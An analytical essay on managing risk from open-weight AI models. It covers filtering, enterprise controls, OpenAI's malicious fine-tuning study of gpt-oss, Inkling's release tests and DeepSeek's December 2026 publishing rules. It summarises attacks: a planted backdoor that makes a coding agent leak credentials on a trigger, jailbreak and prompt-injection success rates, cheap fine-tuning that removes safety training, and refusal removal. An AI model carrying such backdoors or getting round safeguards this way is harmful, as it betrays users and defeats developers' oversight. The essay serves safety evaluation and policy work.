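An attacker can also supply knowledge the model lacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that people can restore "unlearned" knowledge through prompts if the model is good at learning from what it reads. The same should apply to knowledge filtered out of the training data. Someone could paste in scientific papers or connect the model to a search engine, though they would first have to find the right material.

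*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the model's weights represented what it had learned, not from the missing knowledge. Models with different weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds.

A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Suppose it multiplies its input by a × b. Weights of 1 and 1 then give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1 for every input. But a small training step changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. At the same learning rate, the model with the second pair therefore learns about 50 times faster.

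The experiment behind the objection reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance in an unfiltered model, with few resources, by changing only how the unfiltered model's weights were represented. If the objection is right, counting the steps needed to teach a filtered model doesn't show how well filtering protects it, because an attacker could choose a representation that learns faster. This would seriously weaken the claim of tenfold resistance, but filtering could still be useful because a model that never read about a subject may know less about it when someone downloads it. Until other researchers have tested the objection, developers who rely on filtering should probably treat filtering as a way to lower a model's starting knowledge.

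### Who supplies the missing controls

When the developer no longer runs the model, the organisation running it has to provide the filters and monitoring. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance on this from Microsoft and Nvidia on 16 October. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the guidance lists 30 specific risks in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

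Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the file matches the one the developer published. Behavioural tests can't confirm this, because a tampered model may behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated this by hiding a backdoor in a Qwen model, using a public dataset and one rented GPU. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding agent, the model leaked the project's credentials.

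The guidance also warns that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections while its performance stays the same. An organisation that changes a model in any of these ways should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if the developer's own results were good. It should also add controls that it can update quickly, because retraining a model and distributing new weights can take too long when a new kind of attack appears. These controls include input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, limits on the number of requests and human oversight.

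On 1 December, Nvidia followed up the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis has built the same list of risks into a public safety index for open and closed models. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, which helps organisations check that stronger safeguards don't block ordinary work.

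All of this helps organisations that want to be careful, but someone planning an attack won't install an output filter, so protection against attackers has to come from elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop a person from obtaining a dangerous sequence whichever model they used. But it finds little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against risks from AI.

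### Hosted safeguards fail too

Microsoft and Nvidia wrote that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". They are right that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. A small open model that can answer few virology questions correctly may be less dangerous than a powerful hosted model with poor filters. Openness still matters, and Microsoft's copy of the July letter that both companies signed says open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

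Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers using prompt injection (text designed to override a model's instructions) could get past hosted models' safeguards about half the time within ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. One crowd-sourced study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The paper concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the more fundamental weakness.

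This is a good argument against assuming that closed models are safe, but a host can do more after a failure than it implies. Hosted safeguards may fail often, but the company has a chance to notice and respond by screening the data customers upload for fine-tuning, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer can publish a corrected open-weight model, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep using it.

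### Which results still apply after a download

Capability scores are the most useful numbers in a safety report for judging a downloaded copy of a model. They work best as a lower bound, because removing safeguards barely affects the model's knowledge, and users can improve the model with further training or better tools. If tampering damages a copy, an attacker can start again from the original file.

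The lower bound holds only if the developer tested the published weights, without any tools that downloaders can't get. It can also be far too low if the developer counted refusals as wrong answers. A model that can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions but refuses 30 of those 80 would score 50, and could score 80 once someone removed its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this by checking which multiple-choice answer the model assigned the highest probability, even when it would have refused to reply.

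Refusal rates apply to an unaltered copy of the model if the developer measured them without outside filters and the user keeps the same instructions and settings. They may be badly wrong after fine-tuning. A rate measured on the full service, such as Meta's 98% for Muse Spark on dangerous biology questions, may overstate how often even an unaltered copy refuses.

The performance of filters and monitoring carries over only if the new host runs the same systems. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs to report refusals for the model alone. It also needs to measure what the model can do after deliberate tampering. The Singapore Consensus holds that a worst-case assessment requires malicious fine-tuning.

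## Testing the worst case before release: gpt-oss and Inkling

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that developers of recent open models had instead estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

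### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how to train models, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time. They also assumed the attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, presumably because anyone who could would gain little from downloading it. This describes a well-funded criminal group better than a lone hobbyist.

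The main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. OpenAI used the same system it uses to train its own reasoning models. Because gpt-oss had already had a lot of this training, the researchers expected it to improve at particular skills but not to become much more capable overall.

The researchers worked with a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The researchers left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and they doubted that extra fine-tuning would bring it much closer.

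Under the framework, a model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as High, but had judged its closed reasoning model o3 to be below that level. If the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, it should therefore be below High as well. The researchers also compared it with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and, in biology, with human experts.

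### What each stage added in biology

The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, while its scores held up on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Next, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk. They also added specialist biology data. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers used o3 to insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice has.

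They used four main tests:

- **Tacit Knowledge**, multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that specialists rarely write down
- **Gryphon Free Response**, long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat
- **ProtocolQA**, short answers about what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure
- **TroubleshootingBench**, similar questions about 52 procedures that scientists wrote up from their own laboratory work and that nobody can look up online

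Only the Gryphon questions are openly dangerous. The other three tests use harmless questions that draw on skills an attacker would need.

The study presents most of its scores in charts. The model scores in the table come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-generated summary, so small differences between them deserve little weight. The expert scores come from OpenAI.

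| Score, % | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before alteration | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
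| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert figures measure different things. The 80% on Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, while four in five individual experts scored 63% or less. The figures for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are 80th-percentile scores, which only the top fifth of experts exceeded.

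Removing refusals accounted for most of the rise on the Gryphon questions, from zero to 62.5%. Browsing added 8.4 points on Tacit Knowledge. The specialist training, which took the most expert effort, added between 0.3 and 4.6 points per test. On ProtocolQA, which tests the skill this training was meant to improve, the final model scored only 1.7 points higher than the starting model and 11 points lower than o3.

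In Papernotes' figures, o3 scored about one point higher than the altered model on Tacit Knowledge, while Wallace and colleagues write that the altered model beat o3 by one point. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

Comparisons with other open models were mixed. DeepSeek and Qwen scored higher than gpt-oss on the Gryphon questions, and Kimi K2 scored about the same on Tacit Knowledge. But on TroubleshootingBench, the altered gpt-oss beat the best of the other open models by about seven points, and the original beat it by nearly five. Wallace and colleagues report that both leads are statistically significant. TroubleshootingBench is the test closest to real laboratory work, so the study's conclusion that gpt-oss "may marginally increase" the biological capability of open models seems fair, but the increase does not seem trivial.

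The other open models were tested without browsing or malicious fine-tuning, using only prompts designed to get around their refusals. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. It scored three to five points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that seems to combine DeepSeek R1 with web search. Papernotes reports that the altered model scored 53.6% on a test about human pathogens, while o3 scored 49.0%. The altered model stayed below o3 on OpenAI's own tests taken together, but not on every test.

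The worst case on each task is the highest score of any version, and the most heavily trained version doesn't always achieve it. In the same figures, the model scored 42.2% on SecureBio's virology test with its refusals removed, but its score fell to 38.2% after the researchers added browsing and to 36.4% after biology training.

### Why the cyber training achieved little

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. The model could run commands in an isolated environment and browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack requires many linked steps.

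The training raised the professional score by less than the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the result was three percentage points below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero without hints.

The two methods that had helped in biology made little difference here. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures had less to do with knowledge of hacking than with managing time badly, wasting effort on slow commands and giving up too early on promising approaches.

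The researchers also trained the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and they tried having it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method improved the model's score by more than four points.

They also asked how far sheer repetition would get an attacker. They fitted the model's scores to this formula:

**success rate (%) = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))**

Here k is the number of attempts and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The exponent α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If p is 10% and α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

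Using the values that fitted gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. A patient attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably couldn't.

### How the result entered the release decision

OpenAI asked two questions before it published the weights. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached that level, even with OpenAI's own training methods.

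The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing, unaltered open model scored close to the altered gpt-oss.

The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI found them competitive in follow-up tests. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger step. Timing can affect any decision based on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available.

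Wallace and colleagues say that they did not aim to settle the risk level themselves in their study, since OpenAI also considers factors such as available safeguards and how an attack might unfold. In the 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they wrote instead that the results "led us to believe" that the net new harm was limited. The later wording leaves out the decision, though this may only be an editorial change.

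OpenAI later applied the result to its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are versions of gpt-oss that it fine-tuned to classify content. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report*, the earlier worst-case estimates also apply to these models because their training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This argument is reasonable for models that OpenAI trained itself, but it doesn't cover the many versions of gpt-oss that other people have fine-tuned on data OpenAI has never seen.

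### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR published its own account of the review.

OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run in which it had maliciously fine-tuned a different model, o4-mini. METR and the other reviewers then questioned the researchers for an hour, according to the model card. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the reviewers' advice, and METR based its judgment of the outcome on the published study.

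OpenAI accepted only recommendations about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations, and only if they were relevant to catastrophic risk and the company could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR says that, at OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an earlier draft of the study, but that the approval process didn't change its conclusions.

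METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. METR thinks OpenAI carried out five of those six and part of the other. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table shows eight.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some of the resulting changes improved the study a good deal. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench and added the training data on faulty procedures. It also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and retested all the models.

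OpenAI turned down three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in all the evaluations. OpenAI had already tried this in some of them and expected little further benefit from doing more. Another was to estimate how much an open model could help an attacker by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison wouldn't reveal much about real attacks.

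The third was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that dropping it would leave a major gap. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. Without that test, OpenAI would have found it harder to explain why o3 was below High, and the case for gpt-oss relied on the comparison with o3.

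METR's main remaining doubt is about the threshold for High. OpenAI has not published clear criteria for it, such as which expert baselines a model must exceed. When METR raised this again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check much of how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but not whether the threshold is appropriate.

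### How far a failed attack bounds the risk

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, and the model did not reach the High capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This result puts an upper limit on the risk only if OpenAI tried hard enough and later attackers do not have much better methods.

Let S be the score that OpenAI's best attempt reached on some test, W the highest score that any attacker could reach, and T the score at which the model would count as dangerous. The experiment shows that W is at least S. But the release decision depends on W being below T, which is true only if

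**W − S < T − S**

The left side is the capability that OpenAI's attempt missed, and nobody can measure it directly. The right side is the safety margin, which outsiders can't calculate when OpenAI keeps T private.

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI does give an indicative threshold, the experts' score of 36.4%. The maliciously fine-tuned model scored 25.7%, which is 10.7 points lower. All the stages of fine-tuning together had raised the score by only 2.7 points, so an attacker would need a further gain about four times as large to reach the threshold.

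This is reasonably good evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI also had better training tools than most attackers would, and it had access to biology experts. When the researchers asked the model the same question many times and took the most common answer, its biology scores did not rise. Several different methods gave small gains or none, as one would expect if the model were near its limit.

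Weak training could also explain the small gains, however, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons theirs may have fallen short. Their datasets were fairly small and left out some skills. The cyber training, for example, covered codes and ciphers well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model also used basic tools, while other researchers had improved results by dividing an attack among several cooperating agents. OpenAI describes the cyber scores in the model card as probable lower bounds.

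The researchers also did not test whether an attacker could gain from restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Indirect evidence suggests that this might achieve little. The closed model o4-mini is about as capable as gpt-oss in general, and its training included roughly twice as much of this material, yet it did no better on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues still list restoring the texts as a possible source of further gains, and an attacker with a seven-figure budget could try it.

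Researchers could check the strength of the method by using it on a model with a known ability that earlier training had hidden, and measuring how much of the ability came back. The Gryphon questions come close to such a check for refusals, because the score rose from zero to 62.5% as soon as the researchers removed the refusals. There is no equivalent check for knowledge that a model has but rarely uses.

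An attacker could also do more than the assumed budget would allow. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights, which an attacker could start from without paying for the retraining. OpenAI's definition of the attacker excluded this case, and METR was not asked to consider it.

A harder problem is that the downloaded weights will still be available when training methods have improved. The cyber results look especially likely to become outdated, because poor time management and giving up early are general weaknesses of AI agents that developers have been working hard to fix. A better general training method might raise gpt-oss's hacking scores much further than OpenAI's specialised training could. Casper and colleagues note that even a little fine-tuning or longer reasoning has lifted some models significantly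 above their advertised capabilities.

On the other hand, an attacker using 2026 methods would probably not start with a 2025 model. Kimi K3 is far more capable than gpt-oss, and its weights are public too. Better methods may make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI measured, but they would usually make newer open models more dangerous still. The study's bound is therefore fairly convincing for attacks in the months after release. After that, the safety of releasing gpt-oss depends more on which models other developers have published.

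### What Thinking Machines tested

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Inkling, which came out after their paper, is at least one later case.

Thinking Machines, the start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The company released a smaller version on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). It had held back the smaller model's weights until testing was complete, so the tests could at least delay a release.

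Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of assessment. Internal tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the practical use of that knowledge, and many other kinds of misuse. One set of tests compared harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, across 17 languages and all three kinds of input.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break its rules, and Handshake AI examined how it responds to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

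Finally, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and cyber evaluations on these helpful-only variants. It concluded that they gave no new help with such tasks and were comparable to existing open models.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives numbers for only a few of these results. FORTRESS contains adversarial and harmless requests, and StrongREJECT tests resistance to known jailbreaks.

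| Subject | What Thinking Machines published |
|---|---|
| FORTRESS, adversarial requests | 78.0% |
| FORTRESS, harmless requests | 95.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 98.6% |
| Internal weapons and cyber tests | In words: in line with other open-weight models |
| Four outside testers | In words: no meaningful increase in real-world risk |
| Helpful-only variants | In words: no new help with weapons or cyber tasks |
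| Loss of human control | In words: "materially below frontier capabilities" |

The three numbers describe the unaltered model. Inkling's 78.0% is the highest adversarial score among the six open models in the card, but Thinking Machines says that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public. The helpful-only results matter most to a decision about open weights, but the company gives no scores, margins of error or thresholds for them. Readers can't tell whether the variants were far below the best existing open model or just short of it.

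In *Inkling*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) wrote that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Length alone is weak evidence of quality, but one table of helpful-only scores would have made the main conclusion much easier to check.

Thinking Machines' attack also seems to have been weaker than OpenAI's. The company describes training the variants to stop refusing, which was only the first stage of the gpt-oss study, but doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking. The gpt-oss scores give a rough idea of how much a test without the later stages could miss. After the first stage, gpt-oss scored 67.0% on Tacit Knowledge and 62.5% on the Gryphon questions. Browsing and specialist training then raised both scores by about nine points. Inkling may have behaved differently, and its evaluations may already have included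 web access.

Inkling's tests count as adversarial fine-tuning, like OpenAI's, if the term covers any attempt to remove a model's safeguards, but probably not if it means training the model to be as harmful as possible. Meta's helpful-only tests of Muse Spark 1.1, whose weights were closed, were also narrower than OpenAI's.

Thinking Machines had less need of an absolute limit because it argued mostly by comparison. It points out that Inkling isn't among the most capable models, and that people can already download models that are as strong or stronger in the dangerous fields. The card's general results partly support this, since GLM 5.2 outscored Inkling on most of the reasoning and coding tests. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. Inkling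 could still be unusually strong in biology, and only the unpublished scores could show that.

Thinking Machines calls its approach a high-level framework and says the framework will have to change as its models near the frontier. It plans to publish more detailed rules, including conditions for stopping a release. One of its proposals would also make testing less dependent on the developer's own attack. Before publishing a model's weights, a company could keep them on its servers and let customers fine-tune the model on their own data. Many outsiders could then try to push the model further, and the company could watch the results and withdraw access. Thinking Machines offers this kind of fine-tuning through its Tinker service, but it opened Tinker access to Inkling on the same day it published the weights, so it could not use what customers found to decide whether to release the model.

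## Rules for deciding whether weights may be published

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both defended their releases partly by pointing to models that people could already download. If every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to defend. In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted written rules that combine a version of this argument with "red lines", which limit how much risk may remain regardless of what other companies have published.

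### The marginal-risk argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Attackers can already get models with a certain level of dangerous ability.
2. The new model, even after tampering, is not much more capable than those models in any dangerous field.
3. The new model is not much easier to obtain, run or adapt for harm.
4. Publishing its weights would therefore add little harm.
5. The benefits of publishing are greater than that small addition.

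To show what attackers can already get, a developer has to test existing models as thoroughly as its own. OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly than the other open models, which made its own model look more dangerous by comparison. It would be worse for a developer to overstate what attackers can already get by counting a closed model as "available" because people sometimes get around its safeguards, even though the host can withdraw it at any time.

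The claim about the new model's ability needs a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran, with separate results for each dangerous field, since a model with an ordinary average score could still be unusually good at virology.

Publishing a model's weights can give more people access to dangerous abilities even if the model is no more capable than those already available. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising and using it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Size also affects access. If a model that runs on a laptop matched the dangerous abilities of one that needs a rack of GPUs, publishing it would make those abilities available to many more people without raising the highest score among available models.

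The inference from ability to harm is probably the hardest to support, because a small difference in test scores can make a large difference to an attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If a model helps the attacker complete each step 80% of the time, the attack succeeds about 11% of the time. If a slightly better model raises the rate per step to 85%, the attack succeeds about 20% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can often repeat one that failed, but the example shows how a five-point improvement could make a model much more dangerous.

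Direct evidence of benefits is also scarce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy. It relied on related research, such as a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP.

A developer should measure both the risks and the benefits of a release against what people can already download. If a model that is almost as good is already available, the new release adds little risk, but it may not add much benefit either. Comparing the small added risk of one model with the total benefits of open AI makes almost any release look worthwhile.

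### Many small additions

Even if every developer applies the argument honestly, the total risk can grow. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on some test of dangerous ability. Ten developers publish models in turn, and each model scores 5% higher than the best one available at the time. After n releases, the best score is

**100 × 1.05ⁿ**

| Releases so far | Best available score |
|---|---|
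| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 |
| 3 | 116 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 8 | 148 |
| 9 | 155 |
| 10 | 163 |

The best score ends up 63% higher, although no developer raised it by more than 5%. If a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 150, the ninth release crosses that level, and its developer can defend the release with the same argument the first developer used.

A stricter rule, under which no model may score higher than the best one available, would in theory stop the best score from rising. In practice it could still rise, because a developer that finds "no significant difference" between two models may have used a test too small to detect a 5% difference.

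The objection is stronger against an industry's shared rule than against one company's decision. If one of the ten developers withholds its model and the other nine still each improve on the best available model by 5%, the final score is 155 instead of 163. The company has given up its release, but the public is only slightly safer. Özcan and colleagues describe the same problem, observing that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

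Defenders of marginal risk have three possible replies, and each changes the rule in a different way.

One option is to add a fixed limit. A company could use the comparison with other models for ordinary decisions but never publish a model that scores above, say, 150. Meta's framework has this form, since it requires the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" whatever others have released. This rule would prevent the ninth release in the example, but someone has to justify the number. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem by describing its capability thresholds in words, without test scores. A fixed limit is also less useful if another developer ignores it, because when people can already download a model that scores 170, keeping one that scores 155 private protects almost nobody.

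A company could instead measure every new model against the best one available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026, and allow a total increase of 20%. The first three releases in the example would pass, and the fourth, at 122, would not. Eventually, though, a comparison with very old models stops being meaningful. If the company resets the date each year, it allows another 20% each year, which is still slower than 5% per release if developers publish new models every month.

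The third reply is that only attackers' lead over defenders matters. In this simplified model, if defences improve by 5% with each release, attackers gain nothing over the ten releases. If defences improve by only 3%, attackers' advantage grows by about 21%. Thinking Machines similarly argues that a model it holds back today may become less risky as defences improve. The reply is most convincing for cyberattacks, because software companies can repair many flaws within days of learning about them. It is much less convincing for biology, because of Amodei's point about vaccines.

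These replies are compatible, and a sensible rule would probably set a fixed limit and also take defences into account. But a developer that relies on better defences should show that they already exist, because it can't recall published weights if the defences arrive late.

### When safety and business agree

Models below the frontier most easily satisfy rules based on comparison with other models, and they are also the models a company loses least by giving away. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both chose to publish models of this kind. Concern for either safety or revenue could explain these choices on its own.

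To tell the motives apart, an outsider needs a case where they point in different directions.

| | The model adds little danger | The model adds serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping it closed earns a lot** | Business favours keeping it closed, safety allows publishing | Both favour keeping it closed |
| **Keeping it closed earns little** | Both allow publishing | Business favours publishing, safety favours keeping it closed |

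The best evidence of a safety motive would come from the bottom right-hand cell. An outdated model might have few paying users but be unusually good at designing pathogens. If its developer kept that model's weights private and published those of other models of similar age and value, safety would be the natural explanation. Anthropic keeps the weights of its old Claude models private, but it has never published the weights of any Claude model, and fear of distillation could explain that.

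Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its Wan video models with version 2.5, a decision that comes close to the top left-hand cell. A video generator is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, though people can use one to make deceptive or abusive videos. Unless version 2.5 posed a much greater risk of such misuse than earlier versions, the decision looks commercial.

A cancelled release would also be good evidence. A company that announces a date and a licence for a model's weights has presumably already decided that publishing makes business sense. If it then cancels and cites a bad test result, that result is more likely to be the real reason than a business concern. Meta announced in August that it would publish Muse Spark 1.2 and did so in October, so that release doesn't provide this evidence. Outsiders would also need to see the test result, because a company that changed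 its commercial plans could claim to have found a danger.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek is a useful case because it has normally published its strongest models. On 3 December 2026 it put a summary of its rules for managing severe risks on its website. The document is 12 pages long, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. In the document, DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) notes that the company did not announce that it would close any particular model.

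The rules cover four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek runs three kinds of evaluation, which measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well protections work. The distinction between ability and tendency matters most for loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so differently from one that also has the tendency.

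This is reasonable for a hosted model. For a downloadable one, a tendency is weaker protection, because someone can change it by fine-tuning.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with frontier models, including those that companies offer only through controlled access. It does this separately for each risk area, so a model's position on a general leaderboard doesn't decide its level.

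| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protections and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless red-line analysis confirms a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally; committee approval |

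IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, lists testing without guardrails as a condition for open release at L2. 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe a broader rule, under which every model DeepSeek intends to publish is tested without service-level safeguards. The broader rule makes more sense, since people who download an L1 model won't have DeepSeek's filters either.

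A new AI ethics committee at DeepSeek approves open-weight releases at L2 and L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can choose to invite outside experts. Its members therefore work for the company whose releases they judge, and some belong to the teams that build and sell its models. The safety and legal members may object, but the company can overrule them without anyone outside knowing.

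DeepSeek decides on hosted access and downloads separately, so permission to offer a model through its website or API does not authorise it to publish the weights, as Exame explains. DeepSeek writes that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions. If it considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

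### An imagined model under these rules

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that does only moderately well on general benchmarks but is very good at hacking. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Imagined model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 65 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 48 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
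| Harmful manipulation | 57 | 55 | 70 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 50 | 68 | L1 |

For chemical and biological risk and loss of control, the model only has to pass DeepSeek's ordinary safety assessment. For manipulation, DeepSeek has to analyse the red line, apply protections and ask the committee for approval.

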